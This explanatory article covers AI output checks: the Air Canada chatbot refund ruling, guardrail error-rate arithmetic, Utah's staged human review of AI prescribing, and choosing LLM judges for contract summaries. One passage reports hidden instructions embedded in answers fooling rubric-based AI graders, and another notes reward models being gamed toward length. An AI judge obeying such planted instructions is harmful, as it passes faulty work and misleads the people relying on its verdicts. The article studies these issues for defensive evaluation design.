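In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, decided a refund dispute involving a customer-service chatbot's failure. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family.

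Moffatt asked the website's chatbot about these fares. It replied that customers who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, using a refund form. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's "Bereavement travel" page, where the policy did not cover requests made after the trip. Moffatt booked two one-way flights, applied for the reduced rate on 17 November and was still emailing the airline about it in February. An Air Canada representative then admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

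Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the other page. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. The airline's third defence relied on its contract terms, but Air Canada did not supply them.

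Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The airline had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

The damages calculation contains two small arithmetic errors. The fares listed in the decision add up to C$1,640.36, but Rivers gives the total as C$1,630.36 and wrongly corrects Moffatt's figure. The parts of the reduced outbound fare add up to C$464.23, but Rivers gives C$474.23. By Rivers's method, Moffatt should have received C$670.88. A unit test that adds up the figures would have caught both errors but could not have decided the case.

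### Which check could have caught the error?

Air Canada did not explain to the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so we can only analyze what different checks could do. The conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, and the chatbot may simply have displayed text that an employee wrote.

One possible guardrail compares every claim about the policy with the policy itself:

1. It splits the reply into separate claims.
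2. It searches the policy for the passage that covers each claim.
3. An LLM judge decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
4. The application sends the reply only if the policy supports every claim.

Here the claim would be that customers who have already travelled can apply within 90 days. The "Bereavement travel" page contradicts it, and a judge given both would very probably detect the contradiction. The second step, the search, is the weakest, because the judge might have accepted the claim if the search had returned a general page about refunds with a 90-day limit. But the chatbot's reply linked to the correct page, so it should not have been hard to find.

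Another option is to let the chatbot use only wording that staff have approved, which would stop a language model from inventing a right to a refund. But if the chatbot was already displaying an employee's text, the mistake was in the approved wording, and the guardrail would not have caught it. The better remedy in that case is to store each rule once and have both the webpage and the chatbot display it, so that the two always match.

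Handing the question to a person might not have helped either. Moffatt phoned Air Canada the same day, and a representative told him that each flight would cost about C$380 at the reduced rate. The tribunal had no evidence that the representative mentioned whether customers could apply for that rate after travelling. Staff catch an error after a handover only if they know to look for it, so the shop could show them which claim the guardrail flagged.

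Air Canada might not have needed a live guardrail. If the chatbot gave everybody the same reply, the airline would have caught the mistake by asking it one test question before release, "Can I apply after my flight?" Live checks are most useful when a model words its reply differently each time and a team cannot test every version in advance.

### How many good replies a guardrail blocks

Checking every claim in every reply will also block some correct replies. Suppose a company sends 10,000 replies a day and 1% of them are bad. Its guardrail misses 10% of the bad replies (the false pass rate) and blocks 2% of the good ones (the false fail rate).

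| | Blocked | Sent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad replies | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good replies | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The guardrail reduces the share of sent replies that are bad from 1% to 0.1%. But more than two-thirds of the replies it blocks are good. There are 99 good replies for every bad one, so blocking even a small percentage of the good ones produces many false alarms. If staff spend three minutes on each blocked reply, the reviews take more than 14 hours of staff time a day.

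Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad reply does. The company hands 288 replies to staff in order to stop 90 bad ones, so a bad reply has to cost at least 3.2 times as much as a handover. With *p* again standing for the share of good replies, *t* for the true pass rate and *f* for the false pass rate,

break-even cost of a bad reply, in handovers = 1 + *p*(1 − *t*) / ((1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

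If a handover costs a few dollars, an invented right to a refund easily passes this test, but a slightly curt reply probably doesn't. The company might therefore block replies that invent a right to a refund and only record the curt ones.

The break-even point rises as the model improves, because an equally accurate guardrail has fewer bad replies to stop. If a new model writes only 10 bad replies a day, the same guardrail stops 9 of them and still blocks about 200 good ones. A bad reply then has to cost 23 times as much as a handover for the guardrail to break even.

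A second, slower check on the blocked replies can reduce the number of good replies blocked by mistake. Suppose an LLM judge confirms 90% of the bad replies among the 288 and releases 80% of the good ones. The company then blocks 81 bad replies and about 40 good ones. It lets through nine more bad replies a day but wrongly blocks 158 fewer good ones, and only 288 customers wait for the slow check. These rates may be optimistic, because the two checks may share mistakes.

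### Accuracy and delay in recent tests

Published error rates need careful reading. In guardrail research, a "false positive" is usually a harmless item that the guardrail blocks, but Cognition used the term for a bad patch that passes. Many of the guardrails in this research check users' requests rather than the model's replies.

The 2% in the example is realistic for at least one widely used system. In tests reported in *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard, a Meta model that screens for unsafe content, rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.83%. The rate was 1.37% on general instructions and 2.20% on prompts chosen to provoke excessive caution. Two other guardrails rejected only one and three of these prompts, but the paper attributes this to more permissive rules, not to better guardrails overall. A low rate of wrongful blocking is therefore hard to interpret without the catch rate.

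*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that its system blocked 1 of 238 harmless requests (0.42%) and missed 6 of 397 violations (1.5%), taking 22 milliseconds on average. A comparison system was about as fast but blocked 85 of the 238 harmless requests and missed 15% of the violations. With 9,900 good replies a day, the comparison system's rate would mean 3,535 wrongful blocks and COGNIT-Guard's about 42. But one mistake in 238 is also compatible with a true rate of about 2%, which would mean 198 wrongful blocks a day.

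*BACGUARD* (2026) describes a guardrail that stops web requests for data the user has no right to see. Fixed rules made 88–90% of its decisions, and a language model handled the rest, mainly by checking responses for leaked data. The model found one leak that the rules alone had missed. The guardrail blocked none of 1,732 legitimate requests, but a program imitating users generated them. In a separate test, an automated browser reached parts of the applications that the synthetic test data had left out, where an overly strict rule might block real customers.

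Slower checks can be more accurate but impractical. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested ways of detecting harm that builds up over a conversation. When GPT-4o mini read the full transcripts, it perfectly separated harmful from harmless conversations on a benchmark of 240. The paper rules this method out for live use because of its cost, delay and effect on privacy. It also notes that separating conversations well on a safety benchmark is different from having a setting that works on real traffic.

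All of these measurements come from test sets or simulated users, and most concern harmful or forbidden requests, not mistakes about a company's policy. To measure how often a guardrail wrongly blocks replies in ordinary use, a team can record its verdicts for a few days without acting on them and have staff read every reply it would have blocked.

Bad replies that the guardrail misses are much harder to count. In the example, only 10 of the 9,712 replies that pass are bad, so if staff read 300 of those replies at random, they have nearly a three-in-four chance of finding no bad ones. They can learn more from customer complaints or from planting known bad replies and counting how many the guardrail catches, although planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones.

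### A doctor as the guardrail

When a wrong output could injure someone, a company can have people approve every output at first and reduce their role as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with Nolla Health, whose Nolla Derm app began prescribing acne treatments on 5 October 2026. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and the AI draws up a treatment plan.

The AI in Utah's pilot can prescribe only from a short list of topical treatments, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Patients with severe or complex acne go to a human doctor, as Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*.

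Human review then loosens in three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes from the company's announcement:

| Stage | Patients | Human review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it | Four weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
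| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None given |

To move to the next stage, Nolla has to meet safety targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. It also needs the state's written approval.

The physicians act as a guardrail only in the first stage. From the second stage on, they review a prescription after the patient has it, so they can correct a mistake or prompt a change in the system but cannot block the prescription. Protection before the patient gets the prescription then comes from the permitted list and the rules for referring patients. A program can enforce the list without error. The list does not ensure that a cream suits a particular patient, but it limits the harm from a wrong choice. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, explains in KSL's *Utah pilot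 lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that medications that are not topical go to Nolla's clinicians.

The legal terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which the state's licensing division and Nolla's parent company also signed. It grants twelve months of relief from some licensing rules and states that this is not an endorsement. Nolla must follow the attached safety protocol, and all parties must sign any amendment. Nolla's terms of service may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Utah thus settled the question of responsibility before the first prescription, whereas Air Canada tried to distance itself from its chatbot after a customer had relied on it.

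### What 100 cases without an error can show

Suppose the physicians find nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions. If the true error rate is *e* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean record is the solution of

(1 − *e*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives *e* = 2.95%. A perfect first stage would therefore support the statement, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3%. It would not establish that the rate is anywhere near zero. A handy approximation is 3/*n*, so 500 error-free cases would bring the limit down to 0.6%. *BACGUARD* uses the same reasoning for its 1,732 requests without a wrongful block. The approximation gives a limit of 0.17%, and the paper reports a slightly more cautious 0.22%.

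Nolla's target allows some disagreement, so meeting it proves less. If physicians disagree with the AI on 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%. If they would disagree with it 8% of the time in the long run, the AI would have an 18% chance of meeting the 95% target on 100 cases. Not every disagreement is an error, since two treatments may be equally suitable.

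The requirement of no serious adverse events is a weak test of rare harms. If a treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no such case among the first 100 patients and a 61% chance among the first 500. The real risk from creams may be much lower, but the pilot is too small to establish this, so the company has to rely on medical evidence about the drugs.

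The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the first 100 and that physicians recognise errors when they see them. But early adopters may have simpler acne or take better photographs, and physicians who see the AI's prescription before forming their own view may approve a choice they would not have made themselves. Having them write down a treatment first would measure agreement more fairly, but would take more of their time.

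In the third stage, a 10% sample will find recurring faults but miss most isolated ones. If a fault affects *k* prescriptions, the chance that at least one of them lands in the sample is about 1 − 0.9ᵏ. A single wrong prescription has a 10% chance of being sampled, and a fault must affect 22 prescriptions before the chance reaches 90%. Physicians must also review every escalation and side effect, which should catch some faults sooner, as long as patients report them.

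Fadul says that Nolla tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch, but he gave KSL no error rate for them. If a test of that size had found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate for similar cases would be 0.03%. Nolla must send the state monthly reports, but neither has published results from the pilot. The first two stages have minimum lengths, so the third cannot start before 28 December 2026.

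### Results from Utah's renewal pilot

An earlier pilot in Utah has produced a little more evidence. In January 2026 the state agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. Physicians must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then review a random sample of about 10% of later renewals, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore. Counting each class separately is sensible because a good record with one kind of drug is weak evidence about another. If all 250 renewals in a class were free of errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate would be about 1.2%.

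About three months after the launch, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot's terms and progress. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the cases in which its AI and the clinicians disagreed from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found potential weaknesses that a person could exploit deliberately, but the Office thought the guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

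The state's medical licensing board still had concerns. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter sent to the Office on 20 April (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026), as the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledges. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the board considered itself best placed to judge whether renewing a prescription meets the standard of care. The Office declined to suspend the pilot. It considered the system "operating safely at the standard of care" and pointed out that licensed physicians were overseeing the current phase.

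That oversight is a good reason to think patients were safe at the time, but it makes the clean record less informative about the next phase. While a clinician authorises every renewal, the absence of serious incidents reflects the work of both the AI and the clinician. The cases in which a clinician overruled the AI are better evidence of what would happen without clinician review. To estimate that risk, the state would need to know the share of requests in which this happened and how serious each case would have been if nobody had stepped in.

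## Choosing an evaluator for an application, step by step

A refund reply runs to a few sentences, and the same policy covers every customer. A contract summary runs to a page or more, and every contract is different, so a tool that writes summaries for lawyers needs several kinds of check. Its builders can choose them in six steps:

1. List what makes a summary unusable.
2. Split the list into criteria with yes-or-no answers.
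3. Give each criterion the cheapest evaluator that can decide it.
4. Test each evaluator against lawyers' labels.
5. Combine the verdicts into one decision.
6. Schedule rechecks.

### What makes a summary unusable

Lawyers use a summary to avoid reading the whole contract, so the most dangerous faults are those they can't see without reading it. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model's answer about payment terms that contained nothing false. The answer stated that invoices fall due after 45 days, but it left out that the supplier may suspend its services if the customer pays late.

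Most of these researchers worked at Robin AI, which sells contract software. They asked four lawyers how they review a colleague's work. The lawyers typically split the text into separate statements, check each one against the contract, and then look for omissions. One said, "if there are 5 exceptions I check that they are all present". The builders can turn this routine into criteria:

- Every clause that the summary cites exists.
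- Every amount and date matches the cited clause.
- The cited clause supports what the summary says about it.
- The summary omits no important obligation.
- The wording is plain.

They should read a few dozen real summaries before settling the list, because people revise their criteria as they see more outputs.

Splitting answers into separate statements also helps lawyers agree about correctness. On 150 contract questions, two lawyers agreed about correctness 77% of the time when they scored whole answers and 88% when they marked separate statements. They agreed about relevance only 53–54% of the time with either method. "Contains nothing irrelevant" would be a poor criterion because the lawyers' labels would be too inconsistent to test an evaluator against.

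### Tests, judges, rubrics, reward models and people compared

| Evaluator | What it needs | Cost | Typical error | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | A fixed rule and readable text | Developer time to write, almost nothing to run | Rejects a correct amount in an unexpected format | Hard within the rule, easy outside it |
| LLM judge | A prompt, the contract and labels to test it | About 0.3 to 34 cents per call | Overlooks what is missing | Easy, for example with hidden instructions |
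| Rubric applied by a judge | An expert who can write down the standard | Expert time, then one or more judge calls | Passes a fault that no criterion covers | Moderate, since extra material can earn points |
| Reward model | Thousands of comparisons, and retraining | About 64 hours of lawyers' time for 2,000 comparisons, then very little per score | Prefers long drafts | Easy once a model trains against the score |
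| Human review | Qualified people with enough time | About $10 to $79 per document | Skims, or disagrees with colleagues | Harder, though polished text can mislead |

The estimated cost of a judge call is for a 40-page contract of about 30,000 tokens, a 1,000-token summary and a 500-token verdict. In its price list for ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, and $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. A judge that reasons at length costs more because it writes more tokens.

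Judging ten criteria separately means sending the same contract ten times, but providers give a discount for repeated text. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges 5% of the normal input price to reread text it has recently stored. Ten readings of the contract would then cost about $0.20 instead of $1.20.

The costs of human evaluation come from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which lawyers took a median of 4.7 minutes to score a legal document with a rubric and 1.9 minutes to choose between two documents. The researchers valued the lawyers' time at $125 to $1,000 an hour.

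Hidden instructions are a particular risk when the other side wrote the contract. Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, reports a study in which attacks that embedded instructions in an answer succeeded against rubric-based graders 56.9% of the time. A contract could include similar instructions to the judge.

### Assigning the criteria

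A unit test can look up each cited clause in the contract and check that the amounts and dates in the sentence appear in that clause. It has to treat "$1.2 million" and "$1,200,000" as equal. It would still pass a sentence stating that the customer owes $50,000 when the supplier owes it under the clause.

An LLM judge can catch that mistake by comparing one sentence with one clause, which takes much less work than reading the whole contract. Tyler Alexander of Thomson Reuters, which sells the legal assistant CoCounsel, considers this kind of mistake potentially more dangerous than an invented source. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, Alexander (2026) points out that an invented case is fairly easy to recognise when somebody tries to verify it, whereas a real one can look convincing without supporting the claim.

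Omissions are the hardest errors to check. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took accurate notes of medical consultations and made faulty copies by removing, adding or altering a fact. Eight versions of an LLM judge then scored the notes. They scored the faulty note below the intact one in 79–94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50–63% when one had been removed. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50%.

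Fox and colleagues attribute this to the question "is anything missing?", which gives a model no text to examine. They propose listing the facts first, then checking the note for each one. The best ordinary scoring judge detected 8.3% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.5% of intact ones. A prompt that listed the facts first detected 36.9%, still missing most of the notes with omissions, and wrongly flagged 6.2% of intact ones. That prompt also allowed more reasoning, so the list may not explain the whole gain. Fox's company, Composo, sells evaluation tools.

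For the contract tool, one model call would list the obligations in the contract without seeing the summary. A judge would then answer a question about each obligation, such as "Does the summary say that the supplier may suspend the service if the customer pays late?" The list is a rubric for that contract, and the builders can reuse it for every new version of the summary.

The list can also miss clauses. In *ContractEval* (2025), models answered "no related clause" when one existed between zero and over 30% of the time, depending on the model, so a lawyer should check a sample of the lists against their contracts.

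A summary must leave out most of the contract, so the builders also need a written rule for which obligations are important. In Fox and colleagues' study, two models without such a rule barely agreed on how important the same facts were (a kappa of 0.18). Agreement reached 0.66 with a written rule, though that was for a different pair of models and a different set of facts.

A firm with an archive of summaries might use them to learn what lawyers consider important. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with hospital summaries that clinicians had written before language models were common. Its detector cost $0.03 to $0.13 per summary. In a review of 25 admissions, it found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one clinician confirmed as meaningful, compared with 3.3 for a method that used a language model throughout.

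An LLM judge given a few examples can assess whether wording is plain, where a wrong verdict does little harm. FrontierCode similarly uses tests to check behaviour and a judge to assess readability.

If the tool writes several acceptable drafts, it also needs a way to choose one. Yang and colleagues asked 51 lawyers to judge documents that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. When the lawyers compared two documents directly, they chose the better one 66.9% of the time. When they scored documents with a rubric, the better one got the higher score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half.

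These results support using comparisons to choose between drafts, but the better documents were usually longer. A follow-up experiment linked about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing to length. A reward model trained on such choices could therefore learn to favour long summaries. The whole study produced 1,530 comparisons, fewer than the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do noticeably better than chance. Unless the firm already has thousands of comparisons, it should have an LLM judge compare the drafts.

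### How legal judges performed when tested

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, released a benchmark for legal agents in Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*. Harvey and LangChain, which sells tools for building and monitoring agents, then published a study of cheaper ways to grade the benchmark. Ten days after the study, and a month after the benchmark's release, *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* announced 500 more tasks on drafting, reviewing and negotiating contracts.

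In *Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents* (2026), Trivedy, Broekhuizen and colleagues had an agent complete 40 tasks with 2,348 criteria in total. Claude Opus 4.7 judged each criterion separately, and the researchers used its verdicts as the ground truth for testing cheaper judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 48.4% of the criteria that Opus had failed. DeepSeek v4 Flash passed only 10.7% of them, although the researchers estimate that it costs 60 to 1,000 times less than the leading models.

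Judging a whole rubric in one call cost roughly a tenth as much as judging each criterion separately. It raised DeepSeek's false pass rate to 15.6% but lowered Haiku's to 34.7%. Telling DeepSeek to check each part of a criterion and be cautious when the evidence was unclear reduced its false pass rate by only a little over one percentage point, whether it judged the criteria together or separately.

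The study shows that two cheap judges can differ greatly. It doesn't show how often any of the judges is right, because no lawyer checked Opus's verdicts. Opus and GPT-5.5 disagreed on 4.3% of the criteria, and they may have made the same mistakes on others. Both companies also have a commercial interest in making it look affordable to evaluate legal agents.

Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Research Bench*, did test judges against lawyers. Three attorneys and three models each marked 341 criteria for 45 answers to legal questions, with the attorneys' majority as the ground truth. The paper gives the judges' errors as shares of all 341 verdicts. Dividing them by the share of criteria that the attorneys failed (32.3%) or passed (67.7%) gives the error rates here:

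| Judge | Agreement with attorneys | False pass rate | False fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 9% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | 10% | 15% |

Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4, partly because its overall pass rate was closest to the attorneys'. That is sensible for a benchmark, but the contract tool's builders would probably prefer Gemini's lower false pass rate, because passing a bad summary does more harm than rejecting a good one. But the difference comes from only about nine verdicts, so the builders would need to confirm it on their own summaries.

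Supplying an approved answer can make a judge much stricter. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge given the official answer to each legal question passed about 3% of the wrong answers and rejected 15% of the right ones. Giving the contract tool's judge lawyer-approved lists of obligations might have a similar effect.

The builders should also read the cases where the judge and the lawyers disagree. Peng and colleagues describe a case where the criterion required Chinese, but the judge passed an English output because the user had written in English. Clearer instructions to the judge might fix that kind of error. If the lawyers also disagree with one another, the criterion probably needs rewriting.

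### How many labels to collect

Suppose the judge's false pass rate is about 30% and the builders want to know it to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of bad summaries they need is

1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.1² ≈ 81

If 20% of summaries are bad, the builders have to label about 405 random summaries to find 81 bad ones. At 4.7 minutes each, that would take a lawyer 32 hours and cost between $4,000 and $32,000 at Yang and colleagues' rates. Once the builders know the error rates, they can also correct the judge's overall pass rate, as the refund shop did.

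A team can reduce the labelling work by labelling more of the summaries it suspects are bad. Suppose 20% of all summaries are bad, and contracts with several amendments make up a quarter of the total but produce three-quarters of the bad summaries. Then 60% of the summaries in that group are bad, compared with about 7% of the rest. If the judge is equally accurate in both groups, labelling about 150 summaries from each group gives the same precision as labelling 405 chosen at random.

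The results then need weighting, because each label from the larger group represents three times as many summaries. Suppose the judge misses 18 of 90 bad summaries of amended contracts and 6 of 10 bad summaries of other contracts. Pooling these results without weights gives a false pass rate of 24 / 100, or 24%. Counting each bad summary of the other contracts three times gives (18 + 18) / (90 + 30), or 30%, which is the correct estimate for the whole tool.

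Reviewing only the summaries that the judge rejected won't reveal the bad ones it passed. Better places to look are summaries that lawyers complained about, those of unusual contract types, and those on which another judge disagreed.

### When a check is worth its cost

The average value of a check per summary, compared with no check, is

value = *b* × *c* × *L* − (1 − *b*) × *f* × *R* − *k*

where

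- *b* is the share of summaries that are bad;
- *c* is the share of bad summaries that the check catches, or one minus its false pass rate;
- *L* is the loss avoided by catching a bad summary;
- *f* is the false fail rate;
- *R* is the cost of rejecting a good summary;
- *k* is the cost of the check.

The following figures are invented. A fifth of summaries are bad, and rejecting a good one costs $0.50 because the tool has to write another. An LLM judge catches 70% of bad summaries, rejects 10% of good ones and costs $0.02. A person catches 90%, rejects 5% and costs $2. The value of each check depends on the loss from a bad summary:

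| Loss per bad summary | Value of the judge | Value of the person |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0.64 | −$1.12 |
| $50 | $6.94 | $6.98 |
| $500 | $69.94 | $87.98 |

If an error costs $5, the judge is worth using, but the person costs more than the errors they prevent. At $50 the two are about equally worthwhile, and above that the person is the better choice because they catch more errors. If the person costs $10 instead, the low end of the range for lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study, the break-even point rises from $49 to $249.

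The catch rates matter just as much. Fox and colleagues' best single prompt caught 36.9% of omissions, rather than 70%. With that rate and a 6.2% false-alarm rate, the judge is worth $3.65 when the loss is $50, compared with $6.98 for the person.

But people may also catch fewer than 90% of errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors. Review by a person who catches 30% is worth $0.98 at a loss of $50, less than even the weaker judge. The builders should therefore plant errors in some summaries and measure how many their human reviewers catch too.

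They could also have a person read only the summaries the judge passes. With the original rates and a loss of $50, the two checks together are worth $8.06 if the person catches 90% of the bad summaries the judge missed. Those are probably harder than average to catch, however. If the person catches fewer than about 53%, adding the person costs more than it saves.

### Combining the verdicts

Adding up points would let a summary with the wrong liability cap pass if the rest was good. Nagl describes a Polish study in which an LLM judge gave three model-written legal rulings 85 to 90 points out of 100. The official examiners had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

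Harvey's benchmark avoids this by counting a task as complete only if every criterion passes. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria but completed only 27.1% of the tasks. The completion rate may greatly understate the model's usefulness if lawyers can easily fix what is missing, but they would first have to find it.

Requiring every criterion to pass also gives the judge more chances to wrongly reject a good answer. If a judge wrongly rejects each of ten criteria 10% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, a perfect summary passes only 35% of the time. Real mistakes tend to fall on the same answers, so fewer good answers are rejected. In *Legal Research Bench*, which averages nine criteria per question, GPT-5.4's verdict on the whole answer still matched the attorneys' 86.7% of the time.

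The contract tool can give each failed criterion its own consequence:

| What fails | What the tool does |
|---|---|
| A clause number, amount or date | Writes a new summary, and blocks it if the fault remains |
| Support from the cited clause | Sends the sentence and the clause to a lawyer |
| An important obligation | Sends the summary to a lawyer and names the obligation |
| Plain wording | Records the problem and delivers the summary |

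Code should apply these rules and do any arithmetic, since models sometimes add up points wrongly, as Nagl notes. The builders should then test the combined decision by asking lawyers whether they would rely on each summary. If a summary passes every criterion but still misleads, the list needs another criterion.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that a panel of judges can do worse than its best member, by up to 14.7 points. So the builders should compare the panel with its best judge on their labelled summaries before paying for the whole panel.

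### When to test again

The builders should rerun the tests whenever they change the judge, its prompt, or the model that writes the summaries. They also need new labels for any new type of contract.

The software around the judge needs checking too. Vals AI found that judges in Harvey's benchmark could not see tracked changes in Word documents, so they could not tell which text an agent had inserted or deleted. If the contract tool has the same fault, it might summarise a clause the parties have struck out, and a judge reading the same text would approve the summary. A test contract with one deleted clause would reveal the problem.

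Harvey also removed 17 criteria that were impossible to meet. Nagl recommends saving the rubric as a new version when a criterion changes, and regrading everything marked under the old version. The builders need to do this before comparing this month's summaries with last month's.

Once the labels exist, testing a new judge is cheap. Running GPT-6 Luna on 405 labelled summaries would cost about $1.40. Its input price is half what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Luna, so the builders have good reason to try new models as they come out.

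Old labels become less useful as the tool and its contracts change, so lawyers should also label some new summaries every few months. Thirty random summaries would include only about six bad ones, which is too few to measure the false pass rate again but could suggest that it has risen. If the judge passes four or more of the six, the builders should collect more labels, because that would happen only about 7% of the time if the false pass rate were still 30%.
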